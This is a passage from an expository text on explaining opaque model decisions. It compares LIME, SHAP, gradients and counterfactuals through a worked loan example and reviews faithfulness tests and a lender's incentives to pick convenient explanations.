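Engineers have no agreed way to choose this setting. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that an engineer who doesn't know the shape of an opaque model can hardly know what width suits it, and that repeated runs can give different results because the copies are random. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a variant called OptiLIME automatically looks for a width that balances stability against closeness of fit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the straight-line fit with a curved one. The curve matched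 the opaque models more closely on two small datasets, but it is harder to put in a letter than a single number.

LIME is probably most useful to developers, who can investigate anything odd that it turns up. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of the data that could not be detected from its accuracy score.

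### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's prediction and a reference prediction. The share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

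where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

Input i's share is the average change in the prediction when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

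For the loan, take a reference applicant with none of the three facts, whose prediction is 5%. There are six possible orders:

| Order in which the facts arrive | Missed payment adds | High debt adds | Short employment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payment, employment | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Debt, employment, missed payment | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Missed payment, debt, employment | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Missed payment, employment, debt | 10 | 25 | 5 |
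| Employment, debt, missed payment | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Employment, missed payment, debt | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| **Average** | **20** | **15** | **5** |

The shares add up to the 40-point difference between 5% and 45%. The averaging splits the extra 20 points for having both debt and a missed payment equally between the two.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's weights generally break at least one of these conditions, as they did in the fit that reached only 40%.

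The proof doesn't define what it means for an input to be missing. A network built for three inputs can't run on two, so the engineer has to put something in place of the missing one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that there are several ways to do this, and that they give very different results, all of which are legitimate Shapley values.

The simplest method is to take the missing facts from one reference applicant, as in the table. Suppose the engineer instead compares the applicant with someone who has high debt but neither of the other two facts, and whose prediction is 10%. Debt now gets 0 points because both people have it, the missed payment gets 30 and employment gets 5, which add up to the 35-point difference between 10% and the applicant's 45%. This correctly explains why the applicant is riskier than other people in debt,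 but a lender could also choose this reference to keep debt out of the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

Engineers often average over many reference people instead. If half of them have none of the facts and half have only high debt, the shares are 25, 7.5 and 5. The result still depends on who is in the group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different reference samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction. Anyone who keeps a SHAP explanation as a record should therefore keep the reference data with it.

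Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the average prediction among people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. Because this average is hard to calculate, in practice they usually assume that the inputs are independent and draw the missing values from the whole dataset, which amounts to averaging over reference people. This can create people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

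The original definition avoids such people, but it could give age a share even if the network received the applicant's age and ignored it, because knowing that someone is young makes short employment more likely. Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect in a simple model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, where all seven got non-zero shares. Such shares might help a regulator looking for proxies, but they would mislead an applicant who wants to know what the model used.

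Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation. With 20 inputs and 100 reference borrowers, explaining one decision takes about 105 million predictions. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, samples some of the combinations and fits a linear model to them, much as LIME does. It chooses the weights so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. Newer estimators do the same with more flexible models. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the number of predictions engineers can run is often orders of magnitude smaller than the number of combinations. *ShaplEIG* (2026) adds that estimators built on decision trees need a correction before they reliably approach the right answer. A SHAP value for a model with many inputs is therefore usually an estimate, and the engineer should report how much it varies between runs.

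### Gradients

The gradient for each input of a neural network is the rate at which the output changes as that input increases slightly. Training relies on gradients, so anyone with full access to a network can calculate them with little computation. A lender that rents its model usually lacks that access, and models built from decision trees don't have useful gradients because their output changes in steps.

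The gradient at the applicant's own values can give a badly wrong measure of an input's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it produced the entire output.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. Each feature's share is its average gradient multiplied by the difference between its real and reference values. As with SHAP, the shares add up to the difference between the two predictions. The calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time in just one of the orders that Shapley values average over would take 10,000 runs.

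Integrated gradients suit images better than yes/no facts, because a half-bright pixel means something and a black image is a natural reference. Suppose the loan network computes 5 + 5A + 10B + 5C + 20AB, where A is debt, B the missed payment and C short employment, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Starting from an applicant with none of these facts, the method gives debt 15 points, the missed payment 20 and short employment 5, just as SHAP does.

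Now suppose the last term is 20A²B instead. The predictions for all eight possible borrowers stay the same, because 1² is 1 and 0² is 0. But debt now gets 18.3 points and the missed payment 16.7, so the main reason for the refusal has changed. The scores change because the straight line passes through imaginary borrowers who have half a missed payment.

### Shares of a prediction and changes to a decision

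| | High debt | Missed payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all rows count equally | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| LIME, very small kernel width | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| SHAP, reference has none of the facts | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| SHAP, reference has high debt | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Prediction if only this fact is removed | 20%: approve | 15%: approve | 40%: decline |

The counterfactuals in the last row don't depend on a reference applicant or a kernel width. Removing the debt alone gets the loan approved, even when SHAP gives debt a share of zero.

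Both results are correct because they rest on different comparisons. SHAP compares the applicant with someone else and divides the difference in their predictions among the features, whereas a counterfactual compares her with a changed version of herself. An attribution can help an engineer see what drives a prediction, but an adviser who took debt's zero attribution to mean that debt doesn't matter would tell the applicant not to bother paying it off.

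Even the sign of a share can mislead. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a score equals one input minus the square of another, and the second input is 4 for the person being scored. If other people's values for the second input are spread evenly between 2 and 5, it gets a share of −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it gets +12. In both cases, the person should lower that input to raise the score.

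In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained credit models on public data and used LIME and SHAP to list the four highest-scoring inputs for each person a model declined. Many American lenders choose the reasons they give in roughly this way. With a logistic regression on the home equity (HELOC) data, 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no input that the person could change on its own to get approved. Better lists would have helped only some of these people, since 36.8% of those declined needed to change at least two inputs together and 22.2% could do nothing to get approved.

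They propose instead scoring each input by the proportion of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. For the loan applicant, debt scores 1 and short employment scores 0. The missed payment has the largest SHAP share, but it also scores 0 if the lender treats it as a permanent part of her record.

### Counterfactuals that keep the model closed

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give people counterfactuals instead of an account of the model's logic. In their example, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She can use this without access to the model, and the lender doesn't have to publish the model. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to provide such statements for every automated decision, favourable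 or not, so that people could understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

To find a counterfactual, the engineer keeps the model f fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new prediction is from the desired one, y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real person, x. The engineer increases λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues used gradients for this search, so access to the model helps. If a rented model has few inputs, an engineer can just try changes, as in the last row of the table above.

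The explanation depends largely on the measure of distance, d. Wachter and colleagues add up the changes in all the inputs after dividing each by how much that input typically varies among people. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs. They tested the search on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a cruder measure, the search produced impossible earlier grades, such as an average of −1.6. With their preferred measure, it changed the exam scores and kept the earlier grades the same. For the two black students in their table, it also changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the network.

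A counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one change that would have produced a different result. Similarly, telling the loan applicant about her debt doesn't reveal the missed payment, although removing either would have changed the result.

The more useful of these two reasons depends on what the applicant wants to do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting a past one. If a clerk entered the payment against the wrong account, she needs to know about the missed payment so that she can dispute the record. If the record is right, she can't undo the missed payment, and only the debt is useful as advice. The lender doesn't know which applies, so it should give her both reasons.

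### What the advice takes for granted

The explanation "Without the debt, we would have approved you" describes the model correctly, but using it as advice depends on assumptions that *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) details.

The first is that a change to an input corresponds to something a person can do. People can't increase their income directly. They can move to a better-paid job, but that resets their length of employment, which may be another input, so the application may fail even after their income reaches the target. If they wait for a raise instead, they gain on both inputs and may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

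Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent. They argue that this is reasonable for finding mistakes in someone's data and that accurate models of cause and effect are very hard to build. This is a good defence when an applicant contests a decision, because correcting a clerk's error changes nothing else about her, but a poor one when she wants advice that she may spend a year following, because acting on it may change other inputs too.

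The second assumption is that statistics can make different inputs comparable. Based on its own data, one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in a job, while another might use $10,000. They could then give the same person different advice, though neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. The third assumption is that the change would affect nothing in her life except the loan decision. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in her old one to improve her chance of getting a loan.

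The last assumption is that the model won't change. Lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time the applicant has followed it. The advice to pay off the debt is particularly fragile because it only just brings the applicant within the lender's limit. Wachter and colleagues suggest treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model changes. That would protect the applicant better than any improvement to the search, but the lender would bear the cost of outdated promises and would probably want an expiry date.

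Advice can also fail when improving an input doesn't always improve the model's decision. One of the models that Cheon and colleagues trained would approve an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income fell by at least 581, although Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would penalise someone for earning more. Another applicant, who was using 99% of her available credit, would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. These were experimental models, and a lender can prevent such results by restricting the model during training. They still show why a letter should give the exact range that would lead to approval, not just the name of an input.

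Offering several counterfactuals lets people choose the one that fits their lives, and *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) describes a way to generate varied options that also resemble real successful applicants. But each additional counterfactual reveals more of the model. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender that offers enough of them to be really helpful may end up revealing its model. Eight answers would be enough to reveal the loan network.

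### Newer methods for advice

Researchers have since tried to replace some of these assumptions with information about how the inputs affect each other. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender who approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. The applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5. If her spending didn't depend on her income, earning another 0.5 would be enough. If she spends half of any extra income, she needs to earn another 1, and if she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

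Their method also allows for other changes between two applications, as when a student retakes an exam after more teaching but less sleep. Where its assumptions about these changes may not hold, it learns from records of the same people before and after they acted on advice. Lenders that keep such records could find out how often their advice works, which would be useful even without the method.

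An engineer often doesn't know which input affects which. Savings may help someone reduce debt, or debt may prevent her from saving, and the same data can fit both explanations. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which the advice that takes the least effort under each explanation fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt works under either and takes only slightly more effort.

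Such safe advice doesn't always exist. In a simulation with 20 inputs, Li and colleagues found advice that worked under every candidate explanation for 341 of 1,000 people, and it actually succeeded for 251 of them. When they accepted advice that worked under only some of the explanations, they could advise 436 people, but it succeeded for only 184. A lender therefore shouldn't judge an advice system by how many people it advises.

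In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) find out what a particular person can change by asking her before the search begins. They tested this with simulated answers on artificial loan data modelled on German credit records. When applicants could change all four inputs (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration), a thorough search found realistic advice that worked for 96% of them. The share fell to 54% when they could change two inputs and to 22% when they could change one.

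A faster method still found a change that would reverse the decision for 99% of applicants with two changeable inputs. But only 48% of applicants got advice that would leave them with a profile at least as common in the data as their current one. The rest got advice that would reverse the decision but might be very hard to follow. If a search finds no realistic change, the lender should tell the applicant. Cheon and colleagues suggest also notifying the model's developers or a regulator when no change at all would get someone approved.

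## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

For the loan network, high debt accounted for anywhere from 0 to 25 points of the applicant's prediction, depending on the method and its settings. An engineer who wants to put one of these attributions in a letter needs evidence that it is faithful to the network. She can check any statement about the toy example against its eight rows, but for a real model she needs tests that work without the full table.

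Asking an expert whether the explanation looks sensible is a poor test. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that produce an outcome from the features that influence a model's prediction. A faithful explanation identifies only the features that influence the prediction. If the network relies on a quirk in the old loan records, a loan officer will find an unfaithful explanation based on debt more sensible than a faithful one based on the quirk.

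### Randomising the model

One easy test is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image network supposedly relied on. They replaced the learned weights in trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until no learned weights were left. At each step they compared the new map with the original.

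Maps made from plain gradients changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a photograph without a trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the old and new scores, counting plus and minus signs, fell to zero almost at once, a change that someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed.

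In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the random labels but did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what digits look like.

Failing such a test isn't always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The results probably conflict because almost any method will highlight the bird in a photograph of a single bird. An engineer should run the test on cases where different models ought to get different explanations.

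Passing the test proves even less, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also give new results for new weights. The test is best at detecting explanations that don't depend on the model at all. If a lender's letters always gave short employment as the reason, they would fail, because scrambling the network's weights would not change them.

LIME and SHAP don't need access to the weights, so an engineer can test them by training a second model on shuffled loan outcomes and comparing the explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show SHAP explanations from a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy next to those from the same kind of classifier trained on random labels, and the two sets are hard to tell apart.

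### Removing the inputs that an explanation names

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the prediction. Researchers call the size of this change comprehensiveness. They also remove everything except the named inputs and call the resulting drop in the prediction sufficiency. A small drop is good here because it means the named inputs were enough.

Suppose each of the lender's letters gives two reasons, and "removing" a fact means setting it to "no". The prediction for the applicant is 45%, and the lender declines anyone above 20%.

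| Reasons in the letter | Prediction without these two facts | Prediction with only these two facts |
|---|---|---|
| High debt, missed payment | 10%: approve | 40%: decline |
| Missed payment, short employment | 10%: approve | 20%: approve |
| High debt, short employment | 15%: approve | 15%: approve |

Removing the named facts reverses the decision in all three rows, and the first two letters get the same score. Only the second test shows that high debt and the missed payment together are enough for a refusal, and that the other pairs aren't. An engineer who ran only the first test could approve a letter that leaves out the debt.

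Researchers have proposed many such tests, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight of them. Two check whether the explanation's scores track how much the output changes. Three check whether disturbing the inputs it names changes the output, and three check whether those inputs alone support the output or whether disturbing the others leaves it unchanged. The tests measure different quantities, and the paper shows that any two of a set of three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

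They argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, which a list of reasons doesn't do. The list could mean "without these you would have been approved" or "these alone were enough to refuse you". The engineer has to choose a meaning before choosing a test that fits it.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to American refusal notices, using a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that ranks reasons by their Shapley values. In their invented example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the first two reasons, giving each 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more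 than correcting either item in the notice. If a clerk had entered that figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking reasons by the effect of removing each one alone would work in this example, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Removing just one then changes nothing, so the method gives neither any weight. The lender has to justify its choice of method by the purpose of the notice.

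The replacement value matters as much as the choice of test. If a test "removes" an applicant's debt by substituting the value from a reference applicant who also has high debt, the prediction stays at 45% and debt appears irrelevant. SHAP with the same reference also gives debt a share of zero, so its explanation passes because the test relies on the same assumption. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the replacement value. An auditor should use several values, including some that the explanation method didn't use.

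Removal can also create inputs that never appeared in training, such as a photograph with grey squares or a borrower with no income and a large mortgage. The model's outputs for these inputs may reveal little about how it treats real cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effect of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for those changes. Another remedy is to retrain the model without the removed inputs, but this tests a different model from the one that made the decision. The new model may perform just as well without the debt column if it can infer an applicant's debt from her other accounts, even though the old model relied on that column.

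Scores that track the size of a feature's effect may not track its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of artificially changing each feature's strength. The scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and no significant correlation with their direction.

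One popular check tests whether the shares add up to the difference between two predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. SHAP is one of these methods, so a supplier who offers this check as evidence that a SHAP explanation is faithful has shown only that the arithmetic works.

### Repeating the explanation

An engineer can rerun the explanation method on the same applicant, on an almost identical applicant, or on a retrained model. These tests are easy to confuse, but a change in the explanation means something different in each.

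The first test measures the method's own noise, or how much its results vary between runs, so it should come before the others. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports how explanations changed when researchers grouped a numerical input, age, into bands. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Grouping the ages changed LIME's ranking of the inputs less than rerunning LIME did. Without the noise measurement, LIME might have looked robust to the grouping, even though the noise could have hidden a real effect.

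For the second test, the engineer changes an input by an amount that shouldn't matter, such as £5 of income. If the prediction barely moves but the main reason switches from debt to employment, the explanation is too unstable to put in a letter. But a faithful explanation sometimes has to change, because debt affects the loan network's prediction very differently before and after a missed payment. An explanation that always gives short employment as the main reason would pass this test even if it didn't match the model.

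Retraining is the hardest case to interpret. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. The model can get much the same information from either, so retraining it on the same data with a different random seed can change which one SHAP ranks first. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

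They also proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. If two equally good models give the inputs opposite orders of importance, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about at least one of them or leave inputs tied. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models reduced the reversals to below 1%, but the resulting rankings contained ties.

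An average over 25 models is useful for a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It helps a declined applicant much less, because her refusal came from one particular model, which the average may not describe. Caraker and colleagues also studied rankings of overall importance, not explanations of single decisions. If the applicant's explanation changes after retraining, that isn't evidence that the first one was unfaithful, but it is a good reason to ask why the lender picked this model.

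### Comparing methods

Practitioners commonly run two explanation methods and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. It bothered the data scientists when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They ignored differences in the raw scores, which they didn't consider comparable.

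Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word was a feature. In most comparisons, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank under both methods. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image region being ranked. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients hardly agreed about single pixels (0.001).

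To find out how people settle such conflicts, they showed conflicting explanations to 25 participants, about half of them from universities. People often preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer (33%), or chose the explanation that matched their intuition (32%). Another 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

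The study is small and included some students, but the habits it describes are bad. Anyone who chooses the explanation that matches their intuition will miss the cases where a model has learned something it shouldn't have. Choosing a method by reputation isn't much better, since *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, finds that no attribution method is best in all conditions.

Agreement between methods is some evidence that a result doesn't come from one method's peculiarities, as *XALIGN* (2026) argues, but it is weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions. For the loan applicant, LIME with equal weights and SHAP with a reference applicant who has none of the three facts gave identical shares, yet neither shows that debt and the missed payment hurt the application mostly in combination. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*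 (2023) describes training a model so that different methods explain it similarly.

Disagreement between two methods also doesn't show that either is wrong, because they may be measuring different things. The engineer should test the disagreement on the model itself. If one method ranks debt first and another gives it no weight, she can remove debt from the input and check whether the prediction changes.

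### Planting a known cause

All these tests would be easier to interpret if the engineer knew the right answer, which she can ensure by building a model whose reasons she has chosen. For example, she could take a copy of the old loan records, add a meaningless column such as the colour of the application form, and change the outcomes so that everyone with a green form defaulted. A network trained on these records should learn to refuse applications on green forms. She then applies the explanation method to one of these refusals and checks whether it identifies the colour as the reason.

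The engineer first has to confirm that the network uses the colour, by changing green to white and checking that the prediction falls. If the network found another way to fit the data, an explanation that leaves out the colour may be correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* takes the same approach with images that contain two objects. One object determines the label, so an explanation that highlights the other is wrong.

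This test is the most convincing way to reject a method, because it leaves little room to argue that the method was meant to answer another question. A method that can't find the green forms shouldn't be used to explain real refusals. But finding them doesn't show that it would find a weak effect, or one that appears only when three inputs occur together. Some of the planted causes should therefore resemble what the lender worries about, such as a combination of inputs that stands in for age.

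### What attributions cannot reveal

Better settings can't remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods, inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions can be no better than guessing.

The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction for the reference group. It is linear if each input's share depends only on that input's own effect whenever the model only adds up a separate effect for each input. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

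The question is how the prediction would respond if one input changed by up to some chosen amount, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower the risk. The main theorem needs two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around the person's value, and the reference group includes values outside the range in question. (Inputs with many separate values would also do, but yes/no facts like those in the loan table would not.)
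- The model could be any of a rich set of functions. The set must include models that behave in any given way inside the range and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, any rule for reading the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it in a model that doesn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

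A model with only one input, income, shows why. Completeness requires income's share to equal the person's prediction minus the reference group's average prediction. If someone who earns £30,000 has a predicted risk of 20%, and the group's average is also 20%, income's share is zero. But the predicted risk could rise, fall or stay flat just above £30,000, because the predictions for people with very different incomes can offset any of these changes and keep the average at 20%. The share therefore doesn't show how a small change in income near £30,000 would affect the prediction. The same problem arises with more inputs, because a linear method treats each input of an additive model as if it were the only one.

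The theorem limits what someone can safely conclude from SHAP without knowing more about the model. If the model is linear, SHAP gets the direction right. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages, because the theorem could have described a worst case that rarely occurs. For one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the share was wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

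They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients, which depend only on the model's behavior near the person's own values, did much better, but only on some of the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

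Engineers can still test the model directly. If an engineer wants to know whether income matters near £30,000, she can try other incomes and read the predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the model's output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, a test should detect whether changes of up to 5% in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. With ten inputs changing together, about 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detection and no false alarms. With one input, their formula gives a 92% chance after five queries. Testing a specific question therefore takes far fewer queries than testing a broad one. These guarantees don't cover decision trees, because their output can jump.

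Later theory extends the problem to other kinds of explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other cases. It proves that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. A counterfactual correctly describes one imaginary applicant, but someone with £1 more might be refused. Both kinds of explanation become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that the tree has few levels or the output changes slowly. This supports choosing a simpler model, and a lender can also make an explanation more useful by adding a guarantee about the model.

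Another solution is to attribute the output to groups of inputs. According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but attributions to groups can succeed. Grouping also helps when inputs act together, as in the loan network. The explanation "High debt and the missed payment together added 35 points, and short employment added 5" is exactly right when the applicant is compared with someone to whom none of the three applies, and it doesn't divide a joint effect arbitrarily.

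*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists properties that people might want from counterfactual explanations and proves that no method can provide all of them, so the designer has to give some up.

### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful when an engineer is debugging her own model, but fail when a lender has to explain why it refused a loan, because the lender controls too many of the choices behind them. The engineer wants the explanation to be right, whereas the lender may prefer one that is hard to challenge.

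The lender chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference data, and the model itself. Each choice can change the reasons it gives, and it can defend most of these choices as normal practice. On a diabetes dataset, for example, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed. On German credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactuals. A lender could therefore pick a convenient reason without saying anything false. Providers can also deliberately make explanations look innocent.

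Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanations doesn't solve this. An examiner can't show that the lender chose the wrong reference group if there is no right one. She also has to be able to query the model just to check that the explanations relate to it. Once she can do that, they argue, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions themselves, for example by comparing refusal rates for different groups on data she has chosen.

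This is convincing for an examiner looking for discrimination. It is less convincing for the applicant, who can't query the model and is asking about one decision. She needs someone to tell her that a missed payment is on her record. An examiner can check "without the missed payment, we would have approved you" with a single query, and the result doesn't depend on the reference group. The lender can still choose which true statement to make, but a rule could require it to list every fact whose removal alone would have reversed the decision.

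Rules can reduce the lender's discretion in other ways. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a notice explaining why someone was refused should compare that person with people who were only just approved, and one of the methods in the official US guidance does roughly this. Requiring this comparison would stop the lender from choosing a reference group that keeps debt out of the explanation. The lender would still have some discretion over how to rank reasons that act together.

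Bordt and one of his co-authors, Ulrike von Luxburg, have since helped to develop a more constructive answer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers state how far each explanation can be trusted.

Their example is a decision tree trained on German credit data. An applicant learns from the card that she was refused because she has no savings, and that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have been enough. She also learns that any larger amount would work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that changing jobs might alter the result. This is much more useful than the counterfactual alone. If the model is so erratic that the advice holds only for exactly 100 marks, the card has to show that too.

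Someone still has to check the guarantees on a card, because the provider could state false ones. An examiner can disprove a guarantee such as "any amount above 100 marks" with one counterexample, which is rarely possible with a statement such as "savings: 20 points".

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator unwilling to leave the lender any discretion has to forbid opaque models for that use. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this when the two sides have opposed interests.

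### Accepting or rejecting a method

An organisation can turn these tests into a short procedure. It should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because it can make almost any result look acceptable afterwards.

1. **Write down the claim.** "Removing this fact alone would have reversed the decision" is testable. "This fact was important" isn't.
2. **Fix the settings.** Record the method, the reference data, the number of samples and the version of the model, with a reason for each choice.
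3. **Measure the noise.** Explain a few hundred decisions several times each. Reject the method, or increase the number of samples, if the stated reasons change more often than the pass mark allows.
4. **Break the model.** Repeat the explanations on a model trained on shuffled outcomes. Reject the method if they stay the same on cases where they should differ.
5. **Plant causes.** Include an obvious one, a weak one and one that needs two inputs together. If the method misses a type of cause that matters for the intended use, reject it for that use.
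6. **Test the claim on real decisions.** Query the model directly about a random sample of cases and a second sample close to the cut-off, using realistic replacement values. Count how often the claim is false.
7. **Let someone else repeat steps 5 and 6** if the recipient might use the explanation against the organisation. The examiner should choose the cases and the planted causes.

Acceptance covers one claim about one version of the model, so the tests must be rerun after retraining. For the loan letters, step 6 may make the attribution method unnecessary. If the claim is that removing a single fact would have reversed the refusal, the lender can run the model with each fact removed in turn for every applicant and report the results in the letter.

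## Explaining large language models

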